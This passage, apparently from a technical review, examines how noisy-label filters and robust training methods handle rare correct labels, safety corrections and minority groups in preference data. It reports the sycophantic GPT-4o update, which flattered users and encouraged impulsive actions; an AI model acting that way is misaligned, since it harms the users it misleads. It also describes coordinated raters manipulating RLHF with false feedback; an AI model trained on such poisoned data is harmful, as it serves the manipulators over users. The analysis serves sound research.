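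Training on easy examples may barely improve a model's performance on hard ones, even when every label is correct. Burns and colleagues trained models on the correct answers to easy chess puzzles and tested them on puzzles of all levels. Average accuracy improved, but on the hardest puzzles the models did about as well as before training or slightly worse.

A learner can wrongly discount its supervisor's corrections even when the noise rate is limited. Uzunoğlu and colleagues show how to use a small checked sample to choose a score threshold that holds the share of wrong labels among the remaining examples below a target. With a target of 10%, the threshold kept only 16.1% of the examples. The method sets no minimum for how many correct examples of each kind remain. Uzunoğlu and colleagues call for research on whether trust filtering suppresses particular demographic or ideological viewpoints.

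Average accuracy also can't show whether a student has lost the few cases where only its supervisor was right. Suppose a supervisor and a student answer 10,000 yes-or-no questions. Both are right on 6,800 and both are wrong on 600. They disagree on the other 2,600, where the student is right on 2,400 and the supervisor on 200.

A training method that always keeps the student's answer would score 92%, compared with the supervisor's 70%. If training on correct labels would give 94%, the method has recovered about 92% of the gap between 70% and 94%. But it has lost all 200 corrections that only the supervisor could provide. This is a good trade if those cases are a random mix of small mistakes, but it may not be if they are warnings about dangerous medical advice. The average score would be the same in both cases.

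### The warning about GPT-4o

People can discount a warning in a similar way without an algorithm, as managers at OpenAI did when they launched the sycophantic GPT-4o update despite some testers' unease. In its statement of 2 May 2025, OpenAI described the launch as "the wrong call" and said it had to decide whether to delay it "based only on the subjective flags of the expert testers". The user trial that helped to outweigh those warnings relied on aggregate measures such as thumbs-up ratings and side-by-side preferences.

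None of the testers explicitly reported sycophancy, and some were more concerned about the model's tone and style. OpenAI had no launch test for sycophancy, so their unease matched nothing it was measuring, much as a robot that tracks only height has no measure of whether a cup is upright. Besides flattering people, the update validated their doubts, fuelled anger and encouraged impulsive actions. According to OpenAI's *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, 500 million people used the product each week.

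OpenAI responded partly by measuring more, which resembles the proposal to give a robot a larger set of goals. It began adding sycophancy tests to its launch process and planned an optional trial phase in which users could give feedback before a release. It also committed to blocking launches over qualitative warnings, even when user trials look good. The commitment to act on testers' unease matters more for problems that nobody has named yet, because sycophancy tests won't catch them.

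## Can rare correct examples be told apart from mislabelled ones?

Rare correct examples can sometimes be told apart from mislabelled ones if the training program uses more than a single loss value. A mislabelled common picture and a correctly labelled rare one can have the same loss at one moment but behave differently as training continues. Between 2021 and 2024, researchers built several methods that use such differences and tested them mostly on image collections, often with artificial label errors. *Mislabeled examples detection viewed as probing machine learning models* (2024), a survey, calls for finer scores than "correct" or "mislabelled", because examples from a minority class or an underrepresented pattern are sometimes the most important ones.

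These methods work best on errors that contradict many similar examples, but they have trouble with correct judgments that also contradict many similar examples, such as the specialist's warning about the gallstone.

### What a network forgets first

Maini, Garg and colleagues (2022), in *Characterizing Datapoints via Second-Split Forgetting*, measured how quickly a network loses a label it has memorized:

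1. Split the dataset at random into two halves.
2. Train a network on the first half until it reproduces every recorded label, including the wrong ones.
3. Continue training the same network on the second half only.
4. After each epoch, test the network on the first half again.

An example's learning time is the epoch in step 2 after which the network always predicts the example's recorded label. Its forgetting time is the epoch in step 3 after which the network never predicts that label again.

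The paper defines three kinds of difficult example. For mislabelled examples, the researchers changed the correct label to a random wrong one. Rare examples come from subpopulations with only a few members in the dataset. Complex examples come from groups that take more data or a more flexible model to learn, such as photographs in a dataset that otherwise contains handwritten digits. In tests on artificial data, networks forgot mislabelled examples quickly, rare ones slowly and complex ones not at all.

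A simplified case shows why. Suppose a network tells cats from dogs by adding up evidence, and a positive total means "cat". After training on the first half of the data, the usual cat shape adds +3. One cat is mislabelled "dog", so the network memorizes a peculiarity of that picture that adds −4, which brings the total to −1. The second half contains many more correctly labelled cats, and training on them raises the value of the cat shape to +5. The mislabelled picture now totals +1, so the network classifies it as a cat. A rare breed of dog also has a total of −1 after the first half, but from features that don't appear in the second half. Its total therefore stays close to −1, and the network still classifies it as a dog.

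Maini and colleagues prove a version of this for linear models with far more input dimensions than examples. If training on the second half continues forever, the model forgets both mislabelled and rare examples. But with high probability, at some point during this training the model already predicts the mislabelled example's true label and still predicts the rare example's recorded label. The proof assumes that the second half contains no rare or mislabelled examples and that each group's features are unrelated to those of the other groups.

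They also randomly changed 10% of the labels in several image collections and tested how well different measures found the errors. The table gives the probability that a measure ranks a mislabelled example as more suspect than a correct one, where 0.5 is chance.

| Dataset | Learning time | Epochs with the recorded label, first half | Forgetting time | Learning and forgetting combined |
|---|---|---|---|---|
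| CIFAR-10 | 0.740 | 0.900 | 0.938 | 0.958 |
| CIFAR-100 | 0.700 | 0.899 | 0.865 | 0.926 |
| MNIST | 0.973 | 0.998 | 0.997 | 0.998 |

Forgetting time easily beat learning time on the two harder datasets. But on CIFAR-100, counting the epochs in which the network predicted the recorded label worked better than forgetting time alone.

The evidence that the method spares rare correct examples is indirect. Removing the slowest-learned examples from CIFAR-10 lowered accuracy more than removing random ones, which means many of the slowest-learned examples were useful. Removing the fastest-forgotten examples improved accuracy when labels were noisy, and lowered it less than random removal did when labels were not noisy.

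In a more direct test, Maini and colleagues built classes out of subgroups of 32 to 500 pictures each. Learning time depended strongly on subgroup size, while forgetting time hardly did. But even the smallest subgroups had about 16 pictures in the second half, which could have helped the network retain what it had learned, whereas a one-off correction has no similar examples to reinforce it.

The method can also flag correct labels. When a network learned to tell horses from aeroplanes, the pictures it forgot earliest included horses against the sky and planes on green backgrounds. The network had relied on the background, which was misleading in these pictures. Flagging them helps reveal a model's reliance on misleading cues, but a filter that deleted quickly forgotten examples would remove the pictures that could correct it.

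Results also depend on the learning rate in the second stage. The network forgets nothing if the rate is too low, and can forget everything if it is too high.

### Giving neglected examples another chance

A rare example may keep a high loss because the filter never selects it for training. Xia, Liu and colleagues (2021), in *Sample Selection with Uncertainty of Losses for Learning with Noisy Labels*, therefore adapted Co-teaching to select examples using a reduced loss for those it has seldom selected. The idea is to train on such an example and see whether its loss falls, assuming that the loss falls more slowly when the label is wrong.

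In one version, each network selects the examples with the lowest values of

average of ln(1 + ℓ + ℓ²/2) − σ²(t + σ² ln(2t)/t²) / (n − σ²)

where ℓ is a recorded loss, t is the number of recent losses in the average, n is the number of times the network has selected the example, and σ² controls the size of the discount. The logarithm limits the effect of occasional very high losses. A loss of 4.6, for instance, counts as only 2.8.

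Suppose t is 5 and σ² is 0.1, the largest value the researchers tried. An example selected once gets a discount of 0.56, and one selected all five times gets 0.10. This can rescue a borderline example. But a rare correct example with a steady loss of 4.6 would still score 2.2, compared with about zero for a routine example with a loss of 0.1. Xia and colleagues keep the discount small on purpose, because wrong labels receive it too. (As printed, the formula also needs at least one earlier selection. If n is 0, the discount becomes a penalty of 5.)

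They tested the method on versions of MNIST that kept only 1% of the images of the digits 0 to 4, so those five digits together made up about 1% of the data before noise was added. With 10% noise that favoured particular wrong labels, examples with rare labels made up 0.09% of those selected by Co-teaching and 0.60% of those selected by the new method. With 40% noise, the shares were 0.12% for Co-teaching and 0.38% for the new method.

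Accuracy improved much more than these small numbers suggest. At 10% noise, the new method led the others by nearly 30 percentage points on the digits. On similarly unbalanced pictures of clothing, it led by about five points. The selection figures count recorded labels, whether right or wrong, so they are not retention rates for correct examples. But they suggest the filter still lost many rare correct examples.

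A falling loss is also imperfect evidence that a label is right, because training on a wrong label lowers its loss too.

### Comparing losses within one label

Loss can mean different things for different labels. Suppose people label skin pictures with these probabilities:

| True diagnosis | Recorded as mole | Recorded as melanoma | Recorded as dermatofibroma |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mole | 90% | 5% | 5% |
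| Melanoma | 45% | 55% | 0% |
| Dermatofibroma | 30% | 30% | 40% |

A network that learned these probabilities exactly would have a loss of 0.92 on a correctly labelled dermatofibroma, because −ln 0.40 is 0.92. Its loss on a melanoma mislabelled as a mole would be 0.80. A filter that ranked all the pictures together by loss would discard the correctly labelled dermatofibroma first.

Among pictures labelled "dermatofibroma", however, the correct ones have a loss of 0.92 and the mislabelled moles 3.0. Among those labelled "mole", the correct ones have a loss of 0.11 and the mislabelled ones 0.80 or 1.2. Ranking pictures by loss within each recorded label puts the correct ones first every time.

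Gui, Wang and Tian (2021), in *Towards Understanding Deep Learning from Noisy Labels with Small-Loss Criterion*, prove that correctly labelled examples have a smaller loss than mislabelled ones under a condition on the table of probabilities that each true class receives each recorded label. Each diagonal entry must be the largest in its row and column. The theorem compares only examples with the same recorded label. It assumes that the chance of an error depends only on the true class, and that the network is the best possible fit to the noisy data.

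A second theorem allows for an imperfect network. Its guarantee covers a mole mislabelled as a dermatofibroma only if the network's probabilities are within 17.5 percentage points of the ideal ones, which is half the difference between 40% and 5%. A network that has learned only how common each diagnosis is would give a true dermatofibroma about a 1% chance of being one instead of 40%, far outside that limit. The guarantee is therefore least likely to apply to rare diagnoses early in training, when many filters begin discarding examples.

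Gui and colleagues average each example's loss over all of training to smooth out fluctuations, then select the examples with the lowest averages within each recorded label. On CIFAR-10, with 40% of the labels in some classes changed to a similar class, 95.0% of the selected examples had correct labels. Averaging without separating the labels gave 92.0%, and Co-teaching gave 90.6%. Separating the labels made almost no difference when errors affected every class equally.

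These figures measure precision on classes of equal size, so they don't show how many rare examples were kept. The theory also gives every correctly labelled dog the same ideal loss, whether its breed is common or very rare.

### A separate set for hard examples

A filter can also keep doubtful examples apart from probable errors. Yang, Wang and colleagues (2024), in *Coordinated Sparse Recovery of Label Noise*, combine two criteria. One is the loss. The other is an error term that the program learns for each example, which grows when the recorded label seems to need an explanation other than the picture. The program then sorts the examples into three sets:

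- **Clean:** the example passes both tests.
- **Hard:** it passes one test and fails the other.
- **Noisy:** it fails both.

Hard examples keep their recorded labels, but the program trains on them with fewer image distortions than it uses for clean examples. It discards the labels of noisy examples and can replace them with the network's own predictions if those are confident enough.

With 40% image-dependent noise, this selection rule led to a final accuracy of 81.1%, compared with 78.6% for selection by loss within the same training system. At 20% noise, the two were almost equal, at 82.4% and 82.3%. (The table of results names CIFAR-10 for these figures, but they match the paper's results for CIFAR-100.)

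The hard set protects a rare correct example only if the example meets at least one of the two criteria. Both depend on the same network's predictions, so a confident mistake by that network can make a correct label fail both. The error term alone also accepted a shrinking share of all the correct labels as training went on, although eventually more than 90% of the labels it accepted were correct. Yang and colleagues don't report how many of the hard examples were rare or correctly labelled.

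### Comparing examples with held-out data

Another way to judge a surprising label is to ask whether other data could have predicted it. Mindermann, Brauner and colleagues (2022), in *Prioritized Training on Points that are Learnable*, train a small second model on held-out data and score each training example by

current loss − the second model's loss

The difference is called the reducible holdout loss. It is derived from Bayes' rule and estimates how much training on an example would improve predictions on the held-out data. The RHO-LOSS method trains on the examples with the highest scores.

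Suppose the current model has a loss of 2.3 on a correct example of a common kind, and the second model has a loss of 0.2. The score is the difference, 2.1, so the example is worth learning. An example the current model has already learned scores close to zero because its current loss is low. A mislabelled example with a loss of 4.6 under both models also scores zero, since nothing in the held-out data supports its label.

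A rare correct example also scores zero if the held-out data contains nothing like it. Mindermann and colleagues intend this, because they want to train quickly on large amounts of web data and an outlier is unlikely to resemble future test cases. In one test, 80% of the images came from a fifth of the classes, and RHO-LOSS selected slightly fewer images from the rare classes than random selection did. Selecting the examples with the highest loss favoured the rare classes, but in another test, where 10% of the labels were wrong, it also picked far more mislabelled examples than random selection did.

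On Clothing1M, a noisy dataset of clothing pictures, the method reached 69% accuracy in two epochs, while ordinary training took 30 epochs. The method's final accuracy was also two points higher. *Irreducible Curriculum for Language Model Pretraining* (2023) considers the same score for language models and also notes that it gives low priority to noisy samples and outliers.

The second model's training data makes a large difference. In the gallstone case, the specialist's pick has a loss of 6.9 under the main model. If the held-out data includes enough verified medical judgments for the second model to give that pick an 80% chance, its loss under the second model is 0.2. The pair then scores 6.7, the difference between the two losses, and goes to the front of the training order. Mindermann and colleagues suggest using unbiased held-out data in a similar way, so that the method treats every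 group as important. They warn that the method could otherwise favour or neglect minority groups.

### Matching loss curves to known examples

In *Metadata Archaeology*, Siddiqui, Rajkumar and colleagues (2022) compare each example with others whose type they already know. These known examples, called probes, include 250 each of typical pictures, atypical pictures and pictures with random labels. They record the loss on every example after each epoch, then, for each example, find the 20 probes with the most similar loss curves. If 12 of those probes have random labels and 8 are atypical, they estimate a 60% chance that the example is mislabelled and a 40% chance that it is atypical.

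When given new examples of known types, the method chose correctly among the four most distinct types about 82% of the time. Accuracy fell to 78% when the researchers added two more types, examples with random labels and pictures from outside the dataset's usual subject matter. The loss curves of these two types overlapped, which is a problem because developers need to tell novel cases from wrong labels.

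The method also found minority examples in two image collections at least as well as an earlier method that assumes such examples are hard to fit. For this test, Siddiqui and colleagues used a whole validation set with known groups as probes. A developer could similarly collect verified safety corrections to use as probes, but only for kinds of correction that someone has thought of.

### Later tests on preference data

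Zhang, Jing and colleagues (2025), in *Two Minds Better Than One*, applied loss tracking to preference pairs, recording each pair's average loss over several epochs and how much the loss varied. Most pairs had a low average loss, and the researchers call these robust. Non-robust pairs had a high loss, and the model usually ranked them wrongly. The loss on ambiguous pairs varied widely, and some of these pairs were also hard for people to judge.

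The method based on this analysis treats both non-robust and ambiguous pairs as noise. It sorts the data from easy to hard, then two reward models select low-loss pairs for each other, as in Co-teaching. The method leaves out 20% of each batch even when no errors have been added.

The method raised overall accuracy on RewardBench from 64.4% to 74.4% when 40% of the preferences in HH-RLHF were reversed at random, and from 66.5% to 77.6% when none were. But the added errors were random, and the paper doesn't report how many rare correct pairs the method kept.

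One of its results suggests that the non-robust pairs are not all errors. Zhang and colleagues trained reward models on different subsets of the data, used them to train language models, and compared the answers with reference answers. On prompts about harmlessness, the model based on non-robust pairs won 34% of comparisons and lost 20%. If most of those pairs had been backwards, it should have lost more often than it won. The robust pairs did much better, with 64% wins and 18% losses, and on helpfulness the non-robust pairs did lose more often than they won. (The paper says only that the subsets were "50%-sized", so the non-robust one may have included many ordinary pairs.)

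*Small-Margin Preferences Still Matter* (2026) argues that difficult preference pairs contain useful information if training handles them differently. When it trained models with DPO on sets of 5,000 pairs, pairs with a small difference in score between the two answers gave worse results than pairs with a large one. *RLTHF* (2025) uses a reward model's scores to locate both pairs that are hard to judge and pairs that an AI judge has mislabelled. People can then review them, so the method doesn't have to tell the two apart automatically.

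### Lone labels and consistent mistakes

All these methods judge a label by how it relates to the rest of the data or to a chosen set of other examples, not by whether it is true. In the theory of second-split forgetting, for example, how fast a network forgets a label depends on whether similar examples in the second half of the data contradict it.

| Example from the first half | What similar examples in the second half support | Expected forgetting |
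|---|---|---|
| Wrong label on a common kind of example | The true label | Fast |
| Correct label on a rare kind with its own features | Nothing | Slow |
| Wrong label on a rare kind with its own features | Nothing | Slow |
| Correct label that contradicts similar common examples | The opposite label | Fast |

The theorem covers the first two rows. The other two follow from the same reasoning, and the horses against the sky are an example of the fourth row. Maini and colleagues mislabelled only examples from common groups in their tests on artificial data, so those tests did not cover the third row.

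A lone correct label can therefore be impossible to tell apart from a lone wrong one. If only one person has judged an unusual kind of prompt, no similar pair supports or contradicts that judgment, and the loss on it can change in the same way during training whether the person was right or wrong. The gallstone correction belongs in the last row. It resembles many routine questions for which reassurance is the better answer, so further training on those questions would probably make the model forget it quickly, as it would an error.

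Consistent mistakes cause the opposite problem. Suppose 200 of 10,000 preference pairs come from raters who misread an instruction and marked down every answer that recommended seeing a doctor. A random split puts about 100 of these pairs in each half, so training on the second half reinforces the mistake. Their loss falls once the model trains on them, which would make the method of Xia and colleagues more likely to keep them. If the held-out data comes from the same raters, the second model in RHO-LOSS learns the mistake too, and RHO-LOSS prioritises any of these pairs that the main model hasn't yet learned.

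Two hundred correct judgments from a group of specialists could produce the same pattern as a set of mislabelled ones. Telling them apart takes outside information, such as rater IDs, which preference datasets don't reliably include, according to *Rater State Bias in RLHF Preference Data* (2026). Without those IDs, a developer can't tell whether 200 matching judgments came from 200 people or one.

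## Can training protect small groups and resist errors at once?

Training can protect small groups and resist errors at once, to some extent, if the dataset records which group each example belongs to. Without that record, the two aims conflict, as Ren and colleagues described, because methods that resist errors favour examples with low loss, while many that protect small groups favour examples with high loss.

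Roh, Lee and colleagues demonstrated the conflict in *Sample Selection for Fair and Robust Training* (2021). They divided COMPAS, a dataset for predicting whether people will commit another crime, into four sets by sex and recorded outcome. The smallest set had the highest average loss at every epoch, so trimming would discard its examples fastest. After they flipped 10% of the labels, trimming raised accuracy from 50.3% to 53.6%. But it also widened the largest gap between one sex's rate of positive predictions and the overall rate, among people with the same true outcome, from 12.3 to 14.5 percentage points. On an artificial dataset in the same paper, trimming narrowed the gap.

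### Training for the worst-off part of the data

Distributionally robust optimization (DRO) trains a model for the worst case among a set of possible data distributions. When the groups are known, each can be one of those distributions, and training minimizes the highest average loss of any group, a method called Group DRO. Suppose a model's average loss is 0.2 on a group with 98% of the data and 2.0 on a group with the other 2%. Halving the small group's loss lowers the overall average only from 0.236 to 0.216, but it lowers Group DRO's objective from 2.0 to 1.0.

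When the groups are unknown, training can instead minimize conditional value-at-risk (CVaR), the average loss over the fraction α of examples with the highest losses. No group that makes up at least a fraction α of the data can have an average loss above the CVaR. A developer can therefore limit the harm to every group of at least that size without knowing who belongs to it.

A few wrong labels can dominate that average. If 1% of labels are wrong and have the highest losses, they make up half of the worst 2%. In the earlier example of 10,000 preference pairs, 1,470 wrong pairs and 200 safety corrections had the same distribution of losses, so wrong pairs would outnumber corrections by about seven to one among the high-loss pairs. Training on those pairs would mostly teach the model mistakes.

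*DORO* (Zhai, Dan and colleagues, 2021) tested this on COMPAS by comparing ordinary training with CVaR and with χ²-DRO, a variant in which an example's weight rises with its loss above a cutoff. Both kinds of DRO were less accurate than ordinary training, even for the worst-served group, and their accuracy jumped up and down during training. The researchers then removed the 200 examples with the highest loss, retrained the model, and repeated this until 1,000 of the 5,049 examples were gone. On the remaining data, both kinds of DRO were stable and accurate. Flipping 20% of the remaining labels barely affected ordinary training but made both kinds of DRO much worse.

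The label flips are clearer evidence than the removals, because the removed examples weren't necessarily errors. The removal procedure was a form of trimming, which on this dataset probably also discards many correct examples from the smallest set.

### Removing the highest losses first

Zhai and colleagues' method, DORO, combines trimming with DRO. For each batch, it ranks the examples by loss, removes the top share ε as likely errors, and trains on the share α of the rest with the highest loss. In a batch of 100 with ε at 0.05 and α at 0.2, it removes the top five and trains on the next 19, which are 20% of the remaining 95. The other 76 don't affect that training step.

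DORO works if errors have the highest losses and neglected groups come just below them. If a neglected group has the five highest losses, DORO discards it. In the skin-lesion tests by Ma and colleagues, correct labels in the two rarest classes had higher losses than most of the wrong labels, the reverse of the order DORO relies on. DORO wouldn't help with the 10,000 preference pairs either, because the examples just below the cutoff would contain the same mix of errors and corrections.

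DORO improved results on real data. The table shows the lowest accuracy for any group in COMPAS, CelebA (face photographs labelled by whether the person is blond) and CivilComments (online comments labelled by whether they are toxic).

| Method | COMPAS | CelebA | CivilComments |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary training | 68.8% | 53.9% | 64.6% |
| CVaR | 68.2% | 66.4% | 63.9% |
| CVaR with DORO | 69.1% | 72.2% | 68.0% |
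| χ²-DRO | 67.3% | 67.8% | 65.6% |
| χ²-DRO with DORO | 69.2% | 68.3% | 67.2% |

Some of these gains are within the margin of error, and protecting the worst-served group can lower average accuracy. On CelebA, average accuracy was 95.0% with ordinary training and 82.2% with the χ² version of DORO.

The choice of ε also affected accuracy on CelebA's worst-served group, which rose as ε increased to 0.5%, then fell. The smallest group makes up about 0.8% of the data, so DORO removes more examples than that group contains when ε is 1%, the value used in several tests.

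DORO doesn't use group labels during training, but Zhai and colleagues used them to choose the settings and to decide which epoch's model to keep. They tried several ways of making these choices without group labels and found none satisfactory. A developer who doesn't know the groups could therefore run DORO but would struggle to tell which settings and epoch had worked.

The theory gives little reassurance about very small groups. Zhai and colleagues prove that the worst group's average loss is at most the larger of two numbers: three times the loss that DORO minimizes, and

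(3σ / α) × √(ε / (1 − ε))

where α is the smallest group's share of the data and σ² is an upper limit on the mean squared loss. That limit alone already keeps every group's average loss below σ/√α. The theorem improves on this only if ε/(1 − ε) is less than α/9, which for a group with 2% of the data means an ε of about 0.2%. Since ε must be at least the true noise rate, the guarantee says nothing new about such a group at the noise rates common in preference data.

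Li, Diakonikolas and Diakonikolas (2025), in *Distributionally Robust Optimization with Adversarial Data Contamination*, treat errors that enter the data before training separately from changes in the population that happen afterwards. They argue that CVaR and related methods can amplify errors because they give extreme examples more weight. They instead consider the worst case among all populations within a set distance of the correct data. This distance is how far the examples would have to move, on average, to turn one population into the other.

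For linear models with suitable losses, this worst case equals the ordinary average loss plus a penalty on large weights. Methods from robust statistics can then estimate the necessary averages even when an adversary has replaced a share ε of the examples. Li and colleagues prove that the error is proportional to √ε, so cutting that share from 5% to 1% roughly halves the error. The guarantee covers a small group only if a population with many more of its members lies within the chosen distance, and it doesn't extend to neural networks.

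### Quotas for known groups

If the dataset records groups, a filter can rank examples by loss and still keep a minimum presence for each group. Roh and colleagues look for the selection with the lowest total loss in which no group exceeds its quota among the selected examples with a given label. Finding the exact answer would take far too long on large datasets, so they use a greedy procedure:

1. Rank all examples by loss, lowest first.
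2. Go down the list and keep each example unless it would break a group's quota or exceed the estimated number of correct labels.
3. Train on the selected examples, giving extra weight to any group that fell short of its quota.
4. After each epoch, raise the quota of the group with the higher loss and lower the other's.

Low-loss examples from the larger group can no longer take every place. The table shows results on COMPAS with 10% of the labels flipped. FR-Train is an earlier method that also uses a separate validation set.

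| Method | Accuracy | Largest gap, in percentage points |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary training | 50.3% | 12.3 |
| Trimming | 53.6% | 14.5 |
| Trimming with quotas | 52.1% | 4.4 |
| FR-Train, clean validation set | 62.0% | 7.4 |
| FR-Train, equally noisy validation set | 50.2% | 7.3 |

The small gap for quotas is weak evidence, because predictions at 52.1% accuracy are barely better than coin tosses, which would also treat the sexes equally. The researchers had chosen the flips to do as much damage as possible. The artificial dataset provides better evidence, since adding quotas to trimming raised accuracy from 71.6% to 72.7% and cut the gap from 42.4 to 6.4 points. FR-Train's results also suggest that a set of checked labels can help more than a better selection rule.

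Quotas protect the number of examples kept from each group but not the unusual ones, because the filter still selects the examples with the lowest losses within each group. If safety corrections had their own quota, the filter would keep the ones closest to the model's existing predictions.

### Penalizing unequal performance

*Fairness Improves Learning from Noisily Labeled Long-Tailed Data* (Wei, Zhu and colleagues, 2023) keeps every example and penalizes unequal performance instead. It first shows that robust losses, which are designed to tolerate wrong labels, affect classes unevenly. One test used a version of CIFAR-100, a set of photographs in 100 classes, in which the largest class had 100 times as many images as the smallest and 20% of the labels were wrong. Label smoothing reduced accuracy to almost zero on classes that a model with ordinary training recognized less than half the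 time, and raised it on the others. Peer loss tended to reduce accuracy on the classes that the ordinary model recognized well.

Their fairness regularizer adds this penalty to the training loss for each group:

λ × |average probability of the recorded label in the group − the same average over all data|

Groups were formed without labels, either by clustering the images by appearance or by using a pretrained model to split them into a larger and a smaller group. With two groups, the penalty significantly improved results (at a lenient threshold of p < 0.1) in 11 of 12 combinations of method and dataset. With as many clusters as classes, it did so in only 4. With 100 clusters, a batch of 128 images contains little more than one image per cluster, so the cluster averages are very noisy.

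The two-group penalty's effect on accuracy varied widely. On an unbalanced version of CIFAR-10 with half the labels wrong at random, it raised the accuracy of ordinary training from 36.4% to 46.3%. On Clothing1M, which contains real labeling errors, it added about 0.3 points. When the penalty was combined with label smoothing on the unbalanced CIFAR-10 with 20% random noise, accuracy fell from 65.7% to 62.4%.

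The penalty also uses the recorded labels, including the wrong ones. If 30% of one group's labels are wrong and 10% of another's are, a perfect model would match 70% of the first group's labels and 90% of the second's. The penalty would count this gap as unfairness and push the model to fit more of the first group's errors.

### Comparing examples with a reference set

*Optimal Transport Reweighting for Robust Learning under Spurious Correlations and Label Noise* proposes POTER, a method that weights each training image by comparing it with a small reference set instead of using its loss. The reference set contains checked images that have the same label and come mainly from minority groups. The closer an image's features are to the reference set, the more weight it gets. A landbird on land mislabeled "waterbird" gets little weight because it doesn't look much like the checked waterbirds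 on land, while a real waterbird on land gets a lot.

With 30% random label noise, POTER's accuracy on the group of birds it classified worst was 85.3%, compared with 68.9% for a method that corrects labels by looking at similar images. When all the errors were in the minority groups, at a noise rate of 60% in those groups, POTER scored 78.3% and the label-correction method 7.5%. Comparing similar images mostly reinforced the errors because most minority labels were wrong. POTER needs checked examples from each group, and how to protect a group with none is still an open problem.

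### Worst-group training for preference pairs

For language models, Ramesh, Hu and colleagues, in *Group Robust Preference Optimization in Reward-free RLHF*, combined Group DRO with DPO in 2024. They add the group's name to each prompt, so the model can learn different answers for different groups, and minimize the highest DPO loss of any group. After drawing a pair from group g, the program updates that group's weight:

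new weight ∝ old weight × exp(η × (N / N_g) × loss)

where N is the number of pairs in the dataset, N_g is the number from group g, and η is a step size. It then rescales the weights to add up to 1 and multiplies the pair's training step by the group's weight and by N/N_g. The factor N/N_g makes up for small groups appearing less often, so a group's weight depends on its accumulated average loss and not on its size.

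They tested a version with a squared loss on survey answers from Nigeria, Egypt, India, China and Japan, using Gemma-2B, a small language model. It improved accuracy and lowered the loss for the worst-served country, and made the countries' losses more equal. If the paper numbers the countries in the order it lists them, the two worst-served were Egypt and Japan. Japan supplied the most data, so weighting countries by size alone would have missed the problem.

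The experiment doesn't test whether training can protect minorities within a country. Each training pair treated a country's most popular answer as correct and another answer, chosen at random, as wrong, so dissenting views were gone before training began. The main experiments also included no wrong preferences.

Wrong preferences could seriously undermine this method. Suppose one group's raters err at random 30% of the time and another's 5% of the time. Even a model with perfectly calibrated probabilities would have an average loss of 0.61 on the first group and 0.20 on the second. If η is 0.01 and the groups start with equal weights, the first group would hold about 98% of the weight after 1,000 steps. The objective would then not penalize any loss up to 0.61 on the careful group, and a model could reach that loss by giving each response the group picked a probability of only 54%. Worst-group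 training gives more weight to a group with high loss, whether the model serves that group badly or its raters are careless.

*Groupwise Distortion Guarantees for Preference-Based Alignment* (2026) tested group-aware training with noisy comparisons. It measures distortion, which is 1 when a group is as satisfied as possible and rises as satisfaction falls. In a study of coffee ratings, the worst-served group's distortion was 1.09 when training took groups into account and 1.23 when the same method pooled everyone. In a study of text completions, the figures were 1.06 and 1.32. But the groups were known, and the noise came from the Bradley-Terry formula, which mostly reverses close calls. At the two highest noise levels, one version of the group-aware method did slightly worse on coffee than a uniform baseline.

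Other recent methods deal only with noise. *Learning Where It Matters* (2026) lowers the weight of preference pairs with large gaps, which contained more errors in its tests. *Distributionally Robust Listwise Preference Optimization* (2026) uses DRO, but it guards against the worst-case error in ranking the answers to one prompt, so it offers no special protection to small groups.

### Finding the groups, and getting them wrong

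*MaxMin-RLHF* (Chakraborty, Qiu and colleagues, 2024) infers groups from the raters' choices. It first measures the damage from pooling all raters by training a single reward model on the choices of two groups with different tastes, both played by GPT-4.

| Majority to minority | Accuracy on majority | Accuracy on minority |
|---|---|---|
| 1 to 1 | 66.8% | 70.4% |
| 2 to 1 | 72.8% | 48.8% |
| 6 to 1 | 72.4% | 45.2% |
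| 10 to 1 | 71.6% | 42.0% |

Most of the damage had already occurred at two to one, when the minority still made up a third of the raters.

MaxMin-RLHF trains one reward model per group. It assigns each rater to the model that best predicts all of that rater's picks, retrains each model on its raters' data, and repeats. In the tests, every rater was in the right group after four rounds. Using all of a rater's picks should keep occasional mistakes from changing the assignment, but the method requires rater IDs and several picks per person, and the developer must choose the number of groups.

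The program then repeatedly trains the language model for whichever group currently has the lowest expected reward. In a test on one pair of groups, the resulting model beat the original in 57.5% of comparisons for one group and 60.0% for the other. A model trained with a single reward model scored 56.0% and 52.0% when the groups had equal numbers of raters, and 55.1% and 45.1% when the ratio was ten to one. The evaluation used only 50 prompts, so small differences are weak evidence. *MPO* (2025) adds that this kind of training can be unstable and that using several reward models takes a lot of computation.

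Rewards are also difficult to compare between groups. Under the Bradley-Terry formula, adding 5 to all of one group's rewards changes none of its predicted picks. But it makes the group look better served, so the program could stop training for it. The rewards therefore need a common zero point, which the picks don't provide.

Wrong group labels weaken the protection. *Personalized Group Relative Policy Optimization for Heterogenous Preference Alignment* (2026) tested this with film preferences. Using groups raised accuracy from 71.9% to 75.7% and narrowed the gap between the best- and worst-served groups from 12.5 to 11.3 points. These gains shrank as the researchers randomized more of the group labels, and vanished when every label was random. Systematic mistakes, such as always placing specialists with the general public, could do more damage than random ones.

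### Coordinated false feedback

Protecting small groups as much as large ones also helps people who pretend to be a small group. If 30 of 1,000 accounts agree to prefer answers that promote a product, their picks are consistent, so MaxMin-RLHF could give them their own reward model. Training would then favor them whenever their reward was the lowest of any group's, however few they were.

*Strategyproof Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Kleine Buening, Gan and colleagues, 2025) proves that raters can sometimes get a model they like better from MaxMin-RLHF by misreporting their preferences. It also shows that with another method, which maximizes average satisfaction, a single dishonest rater can make the result almost arbitrarily bad. In the worst case, any method that removes every incentive to lie achieves at most 1/k of the best possible average satisfaction, where k is the number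 of raters.

Their compromise estimates how much each rater values each feature of an answer, then takes the median across raters. Under some assumptions, this leaves raters little to gain from lying. But as with the panel of five AI judges, the median discounts a lone extreme rater, whether that rater is lying or is the only specialist.

*Beyond RLHF and NLHF* (Kim, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) proposes a method that ties a group's influence to its size. If 51% of people prefer one answer and 49% another, standard methods can end up always giving the first. The proposed method aims to give each answer about as often as people rank it first, which also limits what a group can gain by lying about its preferences. It needs no group labels, but it can only estimate the proportions, because different populations can produce identical comparisons. Proportional influence makes sense for questions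 of taste, such as how formal an answer should be, but in the gallstone case exact proportionality would give patients the specialist's answer only once in 1,001 times.

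## What can replace discarding, and how can a filter be checked?

Instead of deleting a suspect example, a developer can ask a second judge, set the example's weight by comparing it with a trusted set, keep it at a low minimum weight, or use a separate model for safety judgments. Of these, a second opinion from someone qualified preserves the largest number of rare corrections without restoring the errors, as long as examples are selected for review by something other than their loss. Overall accuracy can't show whether any of these methods works, so the filter needs a separate test.

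### Asking a second judge

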